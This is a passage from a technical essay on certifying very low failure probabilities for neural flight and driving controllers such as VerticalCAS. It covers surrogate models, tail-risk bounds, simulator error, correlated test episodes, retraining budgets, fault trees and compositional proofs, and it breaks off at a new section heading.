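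VerticalCAS has no finite Lipschitz constant L. The pilot gets the advisory with the highest score, so two nearly identical states can lead to "climb" in one episode and "descend" in the other. If the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute, the two flight paths are 1,500 feet apart after 30 seconds. The tester can't fix this by estimating L from simulations, because the steepest change found is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

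### Predicting margins between the tested runs

A surrogate model replaces the Lipschitz constant with a prediction. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, use it to divide a set of parameter values, such as starting positions and speeds, into safe and unsafe regions:

1. Draw random parameter values from a region, simulate each one and compute its STL margin.
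2. Fit a model to half of the results, so that it predicts the margin from the parameters.
3. Measure the prediction errors on the other half, and use the conformal ranking rule to choose an error e that a new prediction exceeds with probability at most ε.
4. Find the lowest margin that the model predicts anywhere in the region. If it is greater than e, call the region safe.
5. If the highest predicted margin is below −e, call the region unsafe. Otherwise split the region and start again on each part.

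On a simulated car climbing out of a valley, with ε = 0.05 and 100 simulations per region, the main method marked 89% of the starting conditions as safe and 11% as unsafe. It needed 364 regions, or at least 36,400 simulations. Splitting a region produces four smaller ones when there are two parameters, and would produce 1,024 if there were ten.

The guarantee covers new parameter values drawn at random from a region, not each value in it. Like other conformal guarantees, it is also an average over calibration sets, so the method can label a region safe even when its failure rate exceeds the 5% limit. Suppose the margin is 20 metres except in scattered pockets, covering 6% of the region, where the controller fails. If the model predicts about 20 metres everywhere, the region passes whenever at most one of the 50 calibration runs lands in a pocket, which happens 19% of the time.

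Fan and colleagues' method gives an infinite interval when there are too few samples. They suggest that it could give any desired guarantee with any number of samples, since a poor model only makes the interval wider. In five tests of a blood-glucose controller, they used only 10 simulations per region, which left five prediction errors for calibration. Their formula then requires the sixth-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so those results don't support a 95% claim.

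For ε = 10⁻⁶, the calibration half needs 999,999 runs, so a single region takes about two million simulations, and the guarantee still holds only on average. The surrogate is useful for mapping where a controller works, but it doesn't reduce the number of simulations needed to support claims about rare failures.

### Tail-risk measures

Another group of methods summarises the worst margins instead of estimating p. The 5% value-at-risk is the margin that 95% of episodes reach or exceed. The 5% conditional value-at-risk is the average margin in the worst 5% of episodes. (Researchers usually apply both to the negative of the margin, so their published figures have the opposite sign.)

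Lindemann and colleagues used these measures to compare four neural networks that keep a simulated car in its lane. The car had to stay within 2.25 metres of its path, and each network drove 1,000 episodes. The table shows lower bounds, each with 99% confidence, for two of the networks. One learned by imitating a conventional controller, and the other learned a safety certificate from the same controller's driving.

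| Measure | Imitation | Safety certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 0.25 m | 0.38 m |
| Margin in all but 15% of episodes | 0.17 m | −0.14 m |
| Margin in all but 5% of episodes | −0.46 m | −1.13 m |
| Average margin in the worst 15% | −1.44 m | −1.82 m |
| Episodes that met the requirement | 97.5% | 86.3% |

The network with the better average margin had the worse tail. Its failures occurred in the first ten seconds of the drive, after which it met the requirement in all 1,000 episodes. An engineer could use this to decide what to fix, but could not have learned it from the average margin alone.

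The bounds themselves need care. Lindemann and colleagues use an inequality similar to Hoeffding's for value-at-risk. For a tail share s, it gives a finite bound only if

N > ln(2/δ) ÷ (2s²).

With s = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,060 episodes, slightly more than the 1,000 they ran. The published 5% values may be the worst margins observed, which would still be valid bounds by the zero-failure rule. The figures for the worst 15% contain no information because Lindemann and colleagues set a floor of −1.25 metres on all margins, which makes an average of −1.44 impossible. They acknowledge that these bounds are very loose and that tightening them would take more data.

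*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit et al., 2024) gives a better bound for value-at-risk. The smallest of N margins is a valid lower bound on the value-at-risk at level s with confidence 1 − (1 − s)^N, which is the zero-failure rule in different notation. In one example, a four-legged robot stayed safe in all 50 trials, which supports a success rate of at least 90% with 99.5% confidence. In another, 300 trials bounded the 1% value-at-risk with 95% confidence, and 20,000 further trials were consistent with the result.

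These claims are much weaker than p ≤ 10⁻⁶. If the 5% value-at-risk is positive, at most 5% of episodes fail. To certify p ≤ 10⁻⁶, the tester has to show that the value-at-risk is positive for a tail share of 10⁻⁶, which takes 3.0 million episodes with the exact rule or 1.8 × 10¹² with the inequality that Lindemann and colleagues used. Akella and colleagues list this as an open problem and write that such claims could take "hundreds of thousands of samples or even more", which is too optimistic for 10⁻⁶ and far too optimistic for 10⁻⁹.

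Conditional value-at-risk can hide failures too. Suppose one controller never fails, and the worst 5% of its episodes all have a margin of 40 metres. Another fails by 10 metres in one of every 1,000 episodes and has a margin of 41 metres in the rest of its worst 5%. Both have a 5% conditional value-at-risk of about 40 metres.

Conditional value-at-risk also requires a limit on how bad a margin can be, because one extremely bad episode could dominate the average. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) builds such a limit into its bounds. For separation the limit is easy to find, since two aircraft can't be less than zero metres apart and the margin therefore can't be below −150. Suppose that 3,000 episodes all have margins of at least 20 metres. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of episodes fall below 20, so the average margin in the worst 5% is at least

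(0.001 × (−150) + 0.049 × 20) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 17 metres.

Margins can also make a large test more informative without making it shorter. If 3.0 million episodes all have margins above 20 metres, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the margin falls to 20 metres or less in at most one simulated episode in a million. If the real separation is always within 20 metres of the simulated one, the same limit applies to failures of the real aircraft.

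## What the count assumes about the simulator and the test procedure

If VerticalCAS completes 3.0 million simulated encounters without a near miss, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one simulated encounter in a million. Pilots, sensors and other traffic may behave differently in real encounters, and the claim carries over only if the tester can limit the effect of those differences. Even within the simulator, the claim holds only if the encounters were independent and nobody changed the controller during the test.

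### Adding the simulator's error

Call the failure probability in the simulator p_sim and the one in operation p_real. The total variation distance D is the largest difference, over all possible events, between an event's probability in the simulator and in operation. Failure is one such event, so

p_real ≤ p_sim + D.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, build this correction into the exact binomial bound by adding an allowance for the simulator's error. The allowance only has to cover the difference in failure probability, not the difference in the probability of every event. They tested the bound on a simulated ant-like robot, with the noise in its starting position deliberately modeled wrong. The bound kept its stated confidence whenever the true difference was within the allowance. But the smallest nonzero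 allowance they tried was 0.05, and they concede that choosing the allowance "may be challenging".

For a target of 10⁻⁹, D must be below 10⁻⁹, and establishing that from data takes billions of observations. Real traffic might include a kind of encounter that the simulator never produces and the controller can't handle. If that kind makes up just over 10⁻⁹ of real encounters, the tester has to observe 3.0 billion real encounters for a 95% chance of seeing one. Flying the controller through that many real encounters would bound p_real without a simulator.

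D also becomes large when a small error repeats. In the VerticalCAS model, pilots respond the wrong way 20% of the time. If real pilots do so 21% of the time, D over a 40-second encounter is about 0.06. The corrected bound is then 6%, no matter how many encounters the tester simulates.

### Limiting the ratio instead

A gentler correction multiplies. Suppose that no episode is more than R times as likely in operation as in the simulator. Summing over all the episodes that end in failure gives

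p_real ≤ R × p_sim.

In the pilot example, each wrong response is 0.21 ÷ 0.20 = 1.05 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, and each right one is slightly less likely. The worst case is 40 wrong responses in a row, so R = 1.05⁴⁰, or about 7. The tester can allow for this by certifying p_sim below 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which takes 21 million failure-free encounters instead of 3.0 million. If real pilots were wrong 30% of the time, however, R would be about 11 million, which is too large to allow for in this way.

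The defensive mixture in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* caps a similar ratio by construction, because the tester knows the nominal density and mixes it into the proposal. Nobody knows the density of real episodes, so the value chosen for R needs supporting evidence. Testers can use recorded flights to bound the real frequency of a simple choice, such as the pilot's response. For quantities with a long tail, such as gusts, it is safer to make the simulated distribution wider than the recordings suggest.

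Suppose a system fails when a gust exceeds six standard deviations, and the simulator draws gusts from a normal distribution. Then p_sim is about 10⁻⁹. But suppose one real gust in 10,000 comes from a distribution three times as wide, perhaps near thunderstorms. That raises the failure probability to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 2,300 times p_sim. A recording of 10,000 real gusts would contain about one from the wider distribution, and it would probably look ordinary, so the engineer would have no reason to doubt the normal model.

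In this example R is infinite, because the ratio of the two densities grows without limit as gusts get stronger. If the engineer has the simulator draw one gust in 1,000 from the wide distribution, R falls to about 1.001. The simulated failure probability rises to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too high but safe to use. This works only because the engineer guessed what kind of gust was missing.

Some real episodes will probably have a ratio above any R that the tester can defend. If η is their share of real episodes, the bound becomes

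p_real ≤ R × p_sim + η.

To certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the tester might allow η to be at most half of that, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. Ruling out a larger η takes 6.0 million recorded encounters. The recordings needn't involve the controller, so the tester can reuse them for many versions of it. But at one encounter per thousand flight hours, collecting that many would take six billion flight hours. Most of the support for a small η therefore has to come from physics, such as limits on how fast aircraft can climb.

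Missing conditions also cause problems in practice. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes software whose developer had tried to avoid depending on GPS and assured the assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Ladkin also considers a program that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurs in the operating history but occasionally occurs in a new application, the program will fail there, even though the two sets of inputs are otherwise identical.

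Accident records, where they exist, can help calibrate a simulator. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) notes that simulated traffic may have the wrong rate of dangerous events because such events are rare in the driving data behind the model. It adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. This assumes that crashes from an error increase in proportion to the error's rate. That is reasonable for crashes with a single cause, but if a crash takes two independent errors, doubling both rates quadruples the crashes.

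### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

Another approach is to measure the simulator's error on the real machine. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses control variates, a standard way to reduce the noise in an average. The method runs the same scenarios in reality and in simulation, then simulates many more. If the scenarios tried in reality are harder than usual in simulation, they were probably harder than usual in reality too, so the method adjusts the real average to compensate. With many simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, 190 paired runs give as precise an estimate as 1,000 real runs alone.

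Prediction-powered inference is a related method that averages many predictions and uses a few real measurements to correct their bias. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and gets a score between 0 and 1. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Across two controllers, the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20–25%. Adding simulations eventually stops helping because the 60 real trials limit how precisely we can estimate the simulator's bias.

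A correlation that is high under one set of test conditions may be low under another. For one of the controllers, the correlation was 0.59 when the objects started from any of four positions. Without the hardest position, it was about −0.05, and the simulations saved no trials. The simulator apparently predicted little beyond the difficulty of that position.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for pairs by training a network to predict real results from whatever data are available, including tests of earlier controllers. Real runs of the current controller then correct the predictions. The method cut the estimate's variance by up to 38.4%, but the estimate is unbiased only if its scenarios come from the distribution expected in operation. Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that *X4Val*'s guarantee also holds only in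 the limit of many samples.

Chen and Weng instead use simulators to choose the bets in a test that can stop at any time. Only real runs settle those bets, so a bad simulator makes the interval wider but not invalid. Their intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 runs or fewer.

These are useful savings for success rates and average scores, but the reported results are nowhere near 10⁻⁶. An interval 0.16 wide can barely separate a success rate of 90% from one of 75%. *Sim2Val* explicitly leaves rare, extreme outcomes aside. Extending the methods to rare failures wouldn't help much either, as a simple calculation shows. In paired runs, let d be the probability that the real run fails while its simulated partner is safe. Then

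p_real ≤ p_sim + d.

After n pairs without such a disagreement, the 95% upper bound on d is 3.0/n, which is 5% for 60 pairs. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁶ takes 3.0 million real runs. A betting test doesn't reduce that number, because only real runs count as evidence and a test that can stop at any time needs at least as many.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, suggest approving the simulator before relying on it. In their illustration, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%. The first simulator gives 2.25%, which is too far off to show agreement within two percentage points at 95% confidence. An improved one gives 2.9% and passes. Another 50,000 simulations produce an interval from 2.7% to 3.0%, but that interval is for the simulator's near-miss rate, and the real rate could still be two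 percentage points away. They warn that the check stops working when failures are rare, because a small real sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that wrongly produces none would agree with it perfectly.

Engineers can also measure how far the real machine strays from its simulated path. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) describes a way to use hardware tests to find a limit that this gap stays within with some minimum probability. The limit is added to the simulated model as uncertainty, and the controller is verified against that model. In the earlier separation example, a 20-metre margin covered the real aircraft only if its separation always stayed within 20 metres of the simulated one. Otherwise the tester has to add the probability of a larger deviation to the failure probability, and that addition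 could still be 1% after 300 flights without such a deviation.

Some newer methods derive a gap for every state, including untested ones, but in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025), the gap is between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator that stands in for reality. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap in the average next state, but rare failures often come from unusually large disturbances.

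### Episodes that share something

Test windows from the same drive are not fully independent. A ten-hour drive contains about 36,000 one-minute windows if a new one starts every second. At most 600 of them can be chosen without overlap, and even those share a car, a day's weather and probably a city. The same problem appears in the illustrative log in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), where six successive decisions by a safety monitor cover what looks like a single approach to one object, from 24.6 metres away to 20.9. Salako and Muhammad treat each decision as a trial but acknowledge that independence is "only approximate, at best".

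Simulated episodes can share conditions too. Suppose a tester saves time by generating 1,000 weather and traffic patterns and running 3,000 encounters in each. If any two encounters in the same group of size m have a correlation of ρ in whether they fail, the variance of the failure count grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is therefore

N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

| Correlation within a pattern (ρ) | Effective sample size | Rough 95% bound with no failures |
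|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | 750,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 97,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the test 31 times less informative, and the tester can't estimate ρ from a test without failures. It is safe to count each pattern as one trial, which gives the bound in the last row whatever ρ is. In a simulator, it is better to draw a new pattern for every encounter.

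A fleet of real cars can't guarantee independent trials. A snowstorm or an error in a shared map can affect hundreds of cars on the same day, making their trips closer to one trial than to hundreds. Running the same software in every car isn't a problem, since the test is about that software.

Failures can also follow one another in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which a failure is followed by another with probability λ. The chance of n runs without a failure is

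(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p ÷ (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹.

For small p, the number of failure-free runs needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.9, failures come in series of ten on average, and certifying 10⁻⁶ takes 30 million runs. A tester who assumes independence and stops at 3.0 million would have a 74% chance, instead of 5%, of passing a controller whose failure probability is just above the target.

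In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao list reasons why failures may occur in series. The inputs may stay for a while in a region that the software can't handle, one failure may corrupt the software's memory, or conditions such as weather may get worse. They also find that a record with no failures sometimes supports less confidence than one with a few, because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, while a perfect record provides no such evidence.

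Restarting the software between episodes helps but may not clear everything. Ladkin mentions that Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared as a source of random numbers, so something from one run can carry over into the next.

### After a failure

Suppose a controller gets through 2.0 million encounters and then fails. Its engineers retrain it, and the new version gets through another 1.0 million. They can't claim 3.0 million, because the new network flew only the last million, and a network with a failure probability just above the target gets through a million encounters 37% of the time. Rerunning the first 2.0 million on the new network doesn't complete the count either, because the engineers used the failure from that run to retrain it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software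 that was tested.

A new count can seem wasteful when the fix is good. Zhao and colleagues analyse the best case, in which the controller has one fault and, if testing finds it, the fix removes it without adding another. If the fault makes a fraction q of scenarios fail, the average failure probability after t random tests is q(1 − q)ᵗ. For 3.0 million tests, that is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, whatever q is. The engineers could then reasonably expect a failure probability well below 10⁻⁶ without a new count. But this is an average rather than a 95% bound, and a hundred such faults could together leave 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Retraining may also fail to remove the fault, or may add another.

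Salako and Muhammad point to Bayesian methods that carry evidence over from an earlier version if the assessor has reason to believe the change was an improvement. For a retrained network, that reason would probably have to come from new tests.

Evidence about the simulator can also become outdated when the controller changes. A new controller may fly closer to other aircraft or brake harder than the old one, and so reach states where nobody has compared the simulator with reality. The approach in *X4Val* can still use results from earlier versions of the controller to train the predictor, as long as the final correction uses runs of the current version.

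### Budgeting for repeated attempts

Each new version also gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass by luck. Vincent and colleagues showed this with 20 plans for turning an egg in a simulated robot hand. They tested each plan in 30 episodes, computed a bound for each with δ = 0.2, and chose the plan with the best bound. If all the plans were equally good, the chosen bound would be correct only when all 20 were, which has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The uncorrected bound was correct in less than the intended 80% of trials, while a corrected one was correct in at least 80%. The correction replaces δ with 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m) for each of m plans when every plan gets its own episodes. If the plans share episodes, it uses δ/m, which is slightly stricter.

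Both formulas require the number of attempts in advance, and engineers rarely know how many times they will retrain. They can instead give attempt number j an error rate of

δ_j = δ ÷ (j(j + 1)).

These shares add up to δ even if the attempts never end. Chen and Weng use the same schedule for repeated looks at the data in one of the methods they compare. For a target of 10⁻⁶ and an overall δ of 0.05, it gives these counts:

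| Attempt | Share of δ | Failure-free episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3.7 million |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 4.8 million |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 6.4 million |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 7.7 million |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 12.2 million |

Even the hundredth attempt takes only about four times as many episodes as a single planned test. With a fast simulator, the extra episodes are worth running because they allow retraining as often as necessary. With real vehicles, starting again from zero is a far greater burden than the extra episodes required by the stricter δ.

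Engineers can also reduce the number of formal attempts by screening candidates first. They may run as many informal tests as they like without using any δ, provided that those tests can't lead to a certificate and the formal test uses new episodes. But every formal attempt counts, including failures the company never disclosed. A regulator who sees only the last result can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the fortieth, so the developer should register each attempt and its share of δ before running the first episode.

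## Building a small probability from larger ones

Aircraft manufacturers show that catastrophic conditions meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour without running billions of hours of tests. They measure the failure rates of separate parts, which can be thousands of times higher, and multiply them. The same calculation could be used for a neural controller with a backup, provided the two fail independently.

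### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a catastrophic condition and works down to the combinations of failures that would cause it. An appendix to the FAA's circular gives an example for a flight of 2.5 hours. One of the combinations needs two failures:

- The first has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so its probability on one flight is 5 × 10⁻⁵.
- The second has a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, but nobody notices it when it happens, and it can last 10 hours before a check reveals it. The probability that it is present is therefore 10⁻⁵.

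If the two are independent, the probability that they occur together is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. Seven such combinations lead to the same condition. Their probabilities add up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, just under the limit.

By the zero-failure rule, showing the two rates separately would take 150,000 and 3.0 million hours of testing. A thousand copies of a part running at once can accumulate 3.0 million hours in about four months. Showing 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour by running the complete system would take 15 billion hours.

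The design in the example still doesn't comply. Where two failures together cause a catastrophe and one can stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA sets two further limits. The probability that the hidden failure is present must be at most 1 in 1,000, and once it is present, the remaining failures must have a rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. One hidden failure in the example has a probability of 4 in 1,000, and the first failure above is twice as frequent as the second limit allows. If a neural controller had a backup that could be broken without anyone knowing, the second limit would require the network alone to fail at most about once in 100,000 hours.

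The FAA also requires the manufacturer to support the claim that failures are independent. It treats any set of failures that can't be shown to be independent as a single failure, and it doesn't allow a single failure to be catastrophic. To find shared causes, engineers check what equipment sits close together, what an outside event such as a fire or a burst tyre would damage, and whether one design or maintenance mistake could affect several parts. One of the FAA's examples of a common cause is a sensor that feeds two systems.

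### Errors in software

This arithmetic applies to parts that wear out or break. The FAA classes mistakes in requirements, design or implementation as errors, which can cause failures but "are not considered to be failures". It accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system might be impossible, or impractical "because of the number of tests that must be accomplished". Manufacturers may instead use development assurance, the strict development process that replaces a tested failure rate for software. The circular refers to DO-178, a standard from the industry body RTCA, for details.

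A network's wrong advisories are errors in this sense, because the weights that produce them are present from the first flight and in every copy. But according to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have so far shown that machine learning can fit the conventional development assurance process only up to level C, two levels below the strictest, and only for selected applications.

An error can still have a probability per encounter. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, explain that software is either right or wrong on each input, but its environment supplies the inputs at random. Failures therefore also occur at random, and a tester can estimate how often. Multiplying two such probabilities is harder to justify than estimating one.

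### A network with a monitor and a backup

Suppose a monitor watches the network's advisories and hands control to a simpler backup when one looks dangerous. If the monitor and backup count as one channel, then

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(second channel fails, given that the network has failed).

Certifying each channel at 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with δ = 0.025, takes 370,000 failure-free episodes per channel, or 740,000 in total. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same encounter is at most 10⁻¹⁰. Testing the complete system to that level would take 30 billion episodes, so the assumption of independence replaces more than 99.99% of the testing.

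If 1% of the network's failures also defeat the second channel, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher than the 10⁻¹⁰ for independent failures. To show that the share is no more than 1%, the tester needs about 300 encounters in which the network fails and the second channel rescues the aircraft every time. If the network fails once in 100,000 encounters, collecting those 300 failures takes about 30 million encounters.

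| Network failures that also defeat the second channel | Probability that both fail | Network failures needed | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 3.0 million |
| 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 300 | 30 million |
| 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ | 30,000 | 3.0 billion |
| 0.001% (independent) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 300,000 | 30 billion |

The last column matches the zero-failure rule for the complete system, so testing the channels together saves no runs. The tester could collect network failures in fewer runs with importance sampling or splitting. But the 300 failures must then include each kind in its true proportion, and a kind that the search misses may be the one that defeats the backup.

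The second channel's certificate is weak evidence about the 1%, because it comes from ordinary encounters, whereas the backup takes over after the network has made things worse. In VerticalCAS, the ownship typically accelerates at about g/3 when it follows an advisory. If the backup takes over with three seconds left, the ownship moves 48 feet, less than half the separation it needs, even if the backup would have handled every encounter from the start.

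Multiplying the two certificates also leaves out false alarms. A monitor may reject a good advisory and hand over to a backup that then fails, so in some encounters the system can be less safe than the network alone. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function, and a needless takeover is an unintended function. Testing the complete system covers these cases.

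### The evidence against independence

Engineers have tried the same idea with ordinary software. In multiversion programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the system acts on the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If they are independent, at least two fail together with probability 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, the hourly figure could lie anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². (The ceiling is really about half that, because a failure of the system takes two versions at once.)

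In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If two versions with that failure rate failed independently, both would fail on about one input in two million. Coincident failures were far more common than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some researchers disputed the experiment, but Butler and Finelli cite other experiments that reached the same conclusion.

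These programs were thousands of times less reliable than aviation requires, so we can't tell from the results how strongly failures would be correlated in better programs. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could measure this. In one of their examples, each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and two fail together at 10⁻⁷, the same ratio as in the 1% case above. A 100-year test would most likely produce no joint failures, and an engineer might conclude that the versions were independent and that joint failures occurred at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰.

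Channels can share failures even when neither influences the other, because some encounters are harder than others. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is hard, and each channel independently fails in 1% of the hard ones and never in the rest. Each channel then fails with probability 10⁻⁵, and both fail together with probability 10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷, so 1% of each channel's failures are shared. Two networks trained on the same simulated encounters could easily have this problem, since both would have little data about the same unusual situations.

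Christensen and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by building the backup from the network's own mistakes. Their "Safety Net" compares a collision-avoidance network with the original lookup table at every grid point and stores the table's entry wherever the two differ. In the best designs, the network matches at least 97% of the table's entries, and the combined system for VerticalCAS takes less than a tenth of the table's storage. Independence isn't needed because the comparison covers every grid point, but the network could still be wrong between those points. The combined system also repeats any dangerous advice in the table.

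### Combining tests and proofs

Compositional verification breaks the system into components and gives each a contract stating what it guarantees and under what conditions. *ScenicProver*, a tool by Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), combines contracts that are supported by simulation tests, supported by computer-checked proofs, or simply assumed.

The tool adds failure probabilities, whereas a fault tree with redundant parts would multiply them. If perception fails with probability at most p₁ and the brakes with probability at most p₂, then at least one fails with probability at most p₁ + p₂, whether or not their failures are related. This bound is safe, but adding two bounds of 10⁻⁵ gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, not 10⁻¹⁰. Proofs reduce the testing needed by covering part of the space.

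The first case study is a car that brakes automatically to keep its distance from the car in front. The car takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is wide enough and that the laser is accurate in clear weather. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. Both conditions hold in 35% of the simulated situations, and the tool uses its whole simulation budget on the other 65%.

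The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind, using satellite navigation and a camera-based position estimate. Assumptions about its sensors and its response to commands, together with proofs, cover 53% of situations. Both studies used eight hours of simulation.

| System | Confidence | Success probability, ordinary testing | Success probability, tests and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
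| Braking car | 99.8% | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% |
| Drone | 99.9% | at least 99.61% | at least 99.81% |

Neither drone test had a failure, so the zero-failure rule explains both bounds. Ordinary testing completed 1,752 runs. The combined method simulated 1,738 and counted another 1,980 as successes because of the proof. This roughly halves the number of simulations needed for a given claim. A target of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence would take 1.4 million simulations instead of 3.0 million, or about nine months instead of 19 at the same simulation speed.

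The braking result is less convincing. Ordinary simulation found that the perception system met its contract in 93.9% of 3,594 valid runs. The combined method gave a lower bound of 95.6% for the same contract, which is too far above the simulated rate to be due to chance. Either the simulated sensors sometimes broke the guarantees that Vin and colleagues assumed, or something else differed between the two tests. They don't discuss the discrepancy.

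Assumptions also limit what more testing can achieve. The car's bound includes an assumed 1% chance that full braking doesn't slow it as expected, so no number of perception tests can raise the bound above 99%. For a target of 10⁻⁶, somebody would have to show that the brakes and sensors break their contracts in fewer than one episode in a million. The case studies don't test a neural network, because the car's camera reading is the true distance plus random noise.

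A change to one component doesn't invalidate the evidence about the others, which helps when engineers retrain a network often. Writing the proofs is also getting easier. Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the car by hand, which took considerable time. The AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the ones for the drone in a few minutes. A proof checker verified both sets, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the agent.

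### Calculating the probability without sampling

The 2021 study by Katz and colleagues builds the failure probability from the probabilities of single seconds. After listing the advisories that the VerticalCAS networks could give in each small cell of states, it treats the encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The calculation works backwards from the end:

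1. Give a probability of 1 to every cell at τ = 0 that overlaps the region where the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically.
2. For an earlier cell, take each advisory that the networks might give there and each combination of accelerations that might follow. Find the cells that the aircraft could reach, and use the highest collision probability among them.
3. Average these values over the accelerations, then keep the result for the worst advisory.
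4. Repeat until τ = 40.

As a formula, with pᵢ for the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, the bound for cell c is

P(c) = max over advisories Σ pᵢ × max P(c′),

where the second maximum is over the cells c′ that this combination can lead to.

Taking the worst case at every step makes the bound valid but can make it useless, so the method splits cells further where the outcome is sensitive. Katz and colleagues measured the effect on a simplified problem in which the intruder always starts out descending at 90 feet per second.

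| Where the method splits cells | Number of cells | Time | Bound at τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where several advisories are possible | 340,000 | 3 minutes | 1.0 |
| Also where possible next cells differ by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 0.372 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.031 |
| Also where possible advisories differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 1.8 hours | 0.027 |

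In the full problem, the bound was 0.0473 for aircraft in level flight, not far below the 0.0605 for the worst starting state. In the cases Katz and colleagues plotted, the bound was fairly close to the results of ordinary simulation. Much of the 6% is therefore probably real risk in the model, which includes unreliable pilots, and finer cells alone wouldn't bring the bound anywhere near 10⁻⁶.

The method can handle very small probabilities. One particular sequence of 40 intruder accelerations has a probability of (1/3)⁴⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁰, and the calculation includes it without simulating any runs. There is no δ because nothing is sampled. If a system's failures were rare enough, the same approach could in principle certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

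But the probabilities for each second are assumptions, and the calculation multiplies them as a fault tree does. In the model, a pilot responding to a climb or descend advisory goes the wrong way 20% of the time, independently each second. Five wrong responses in a row have a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If a pilot who misunderstands an advisory keeps misunderstanding it, the probability could be close to 20%. An analyst can add the pilot's confusion to the state, but every extra variable multiplies the number of cells.

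This growth limits the method to controllers with few inputs. Each VerticalCAS network has four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units, and Katz and colleagues expect the method to scale poorly to inputs such as images. The method also requires a written model of the dynamics, whereas counting failures requires only a simulator.

### Starting from a belief that the controller never fails

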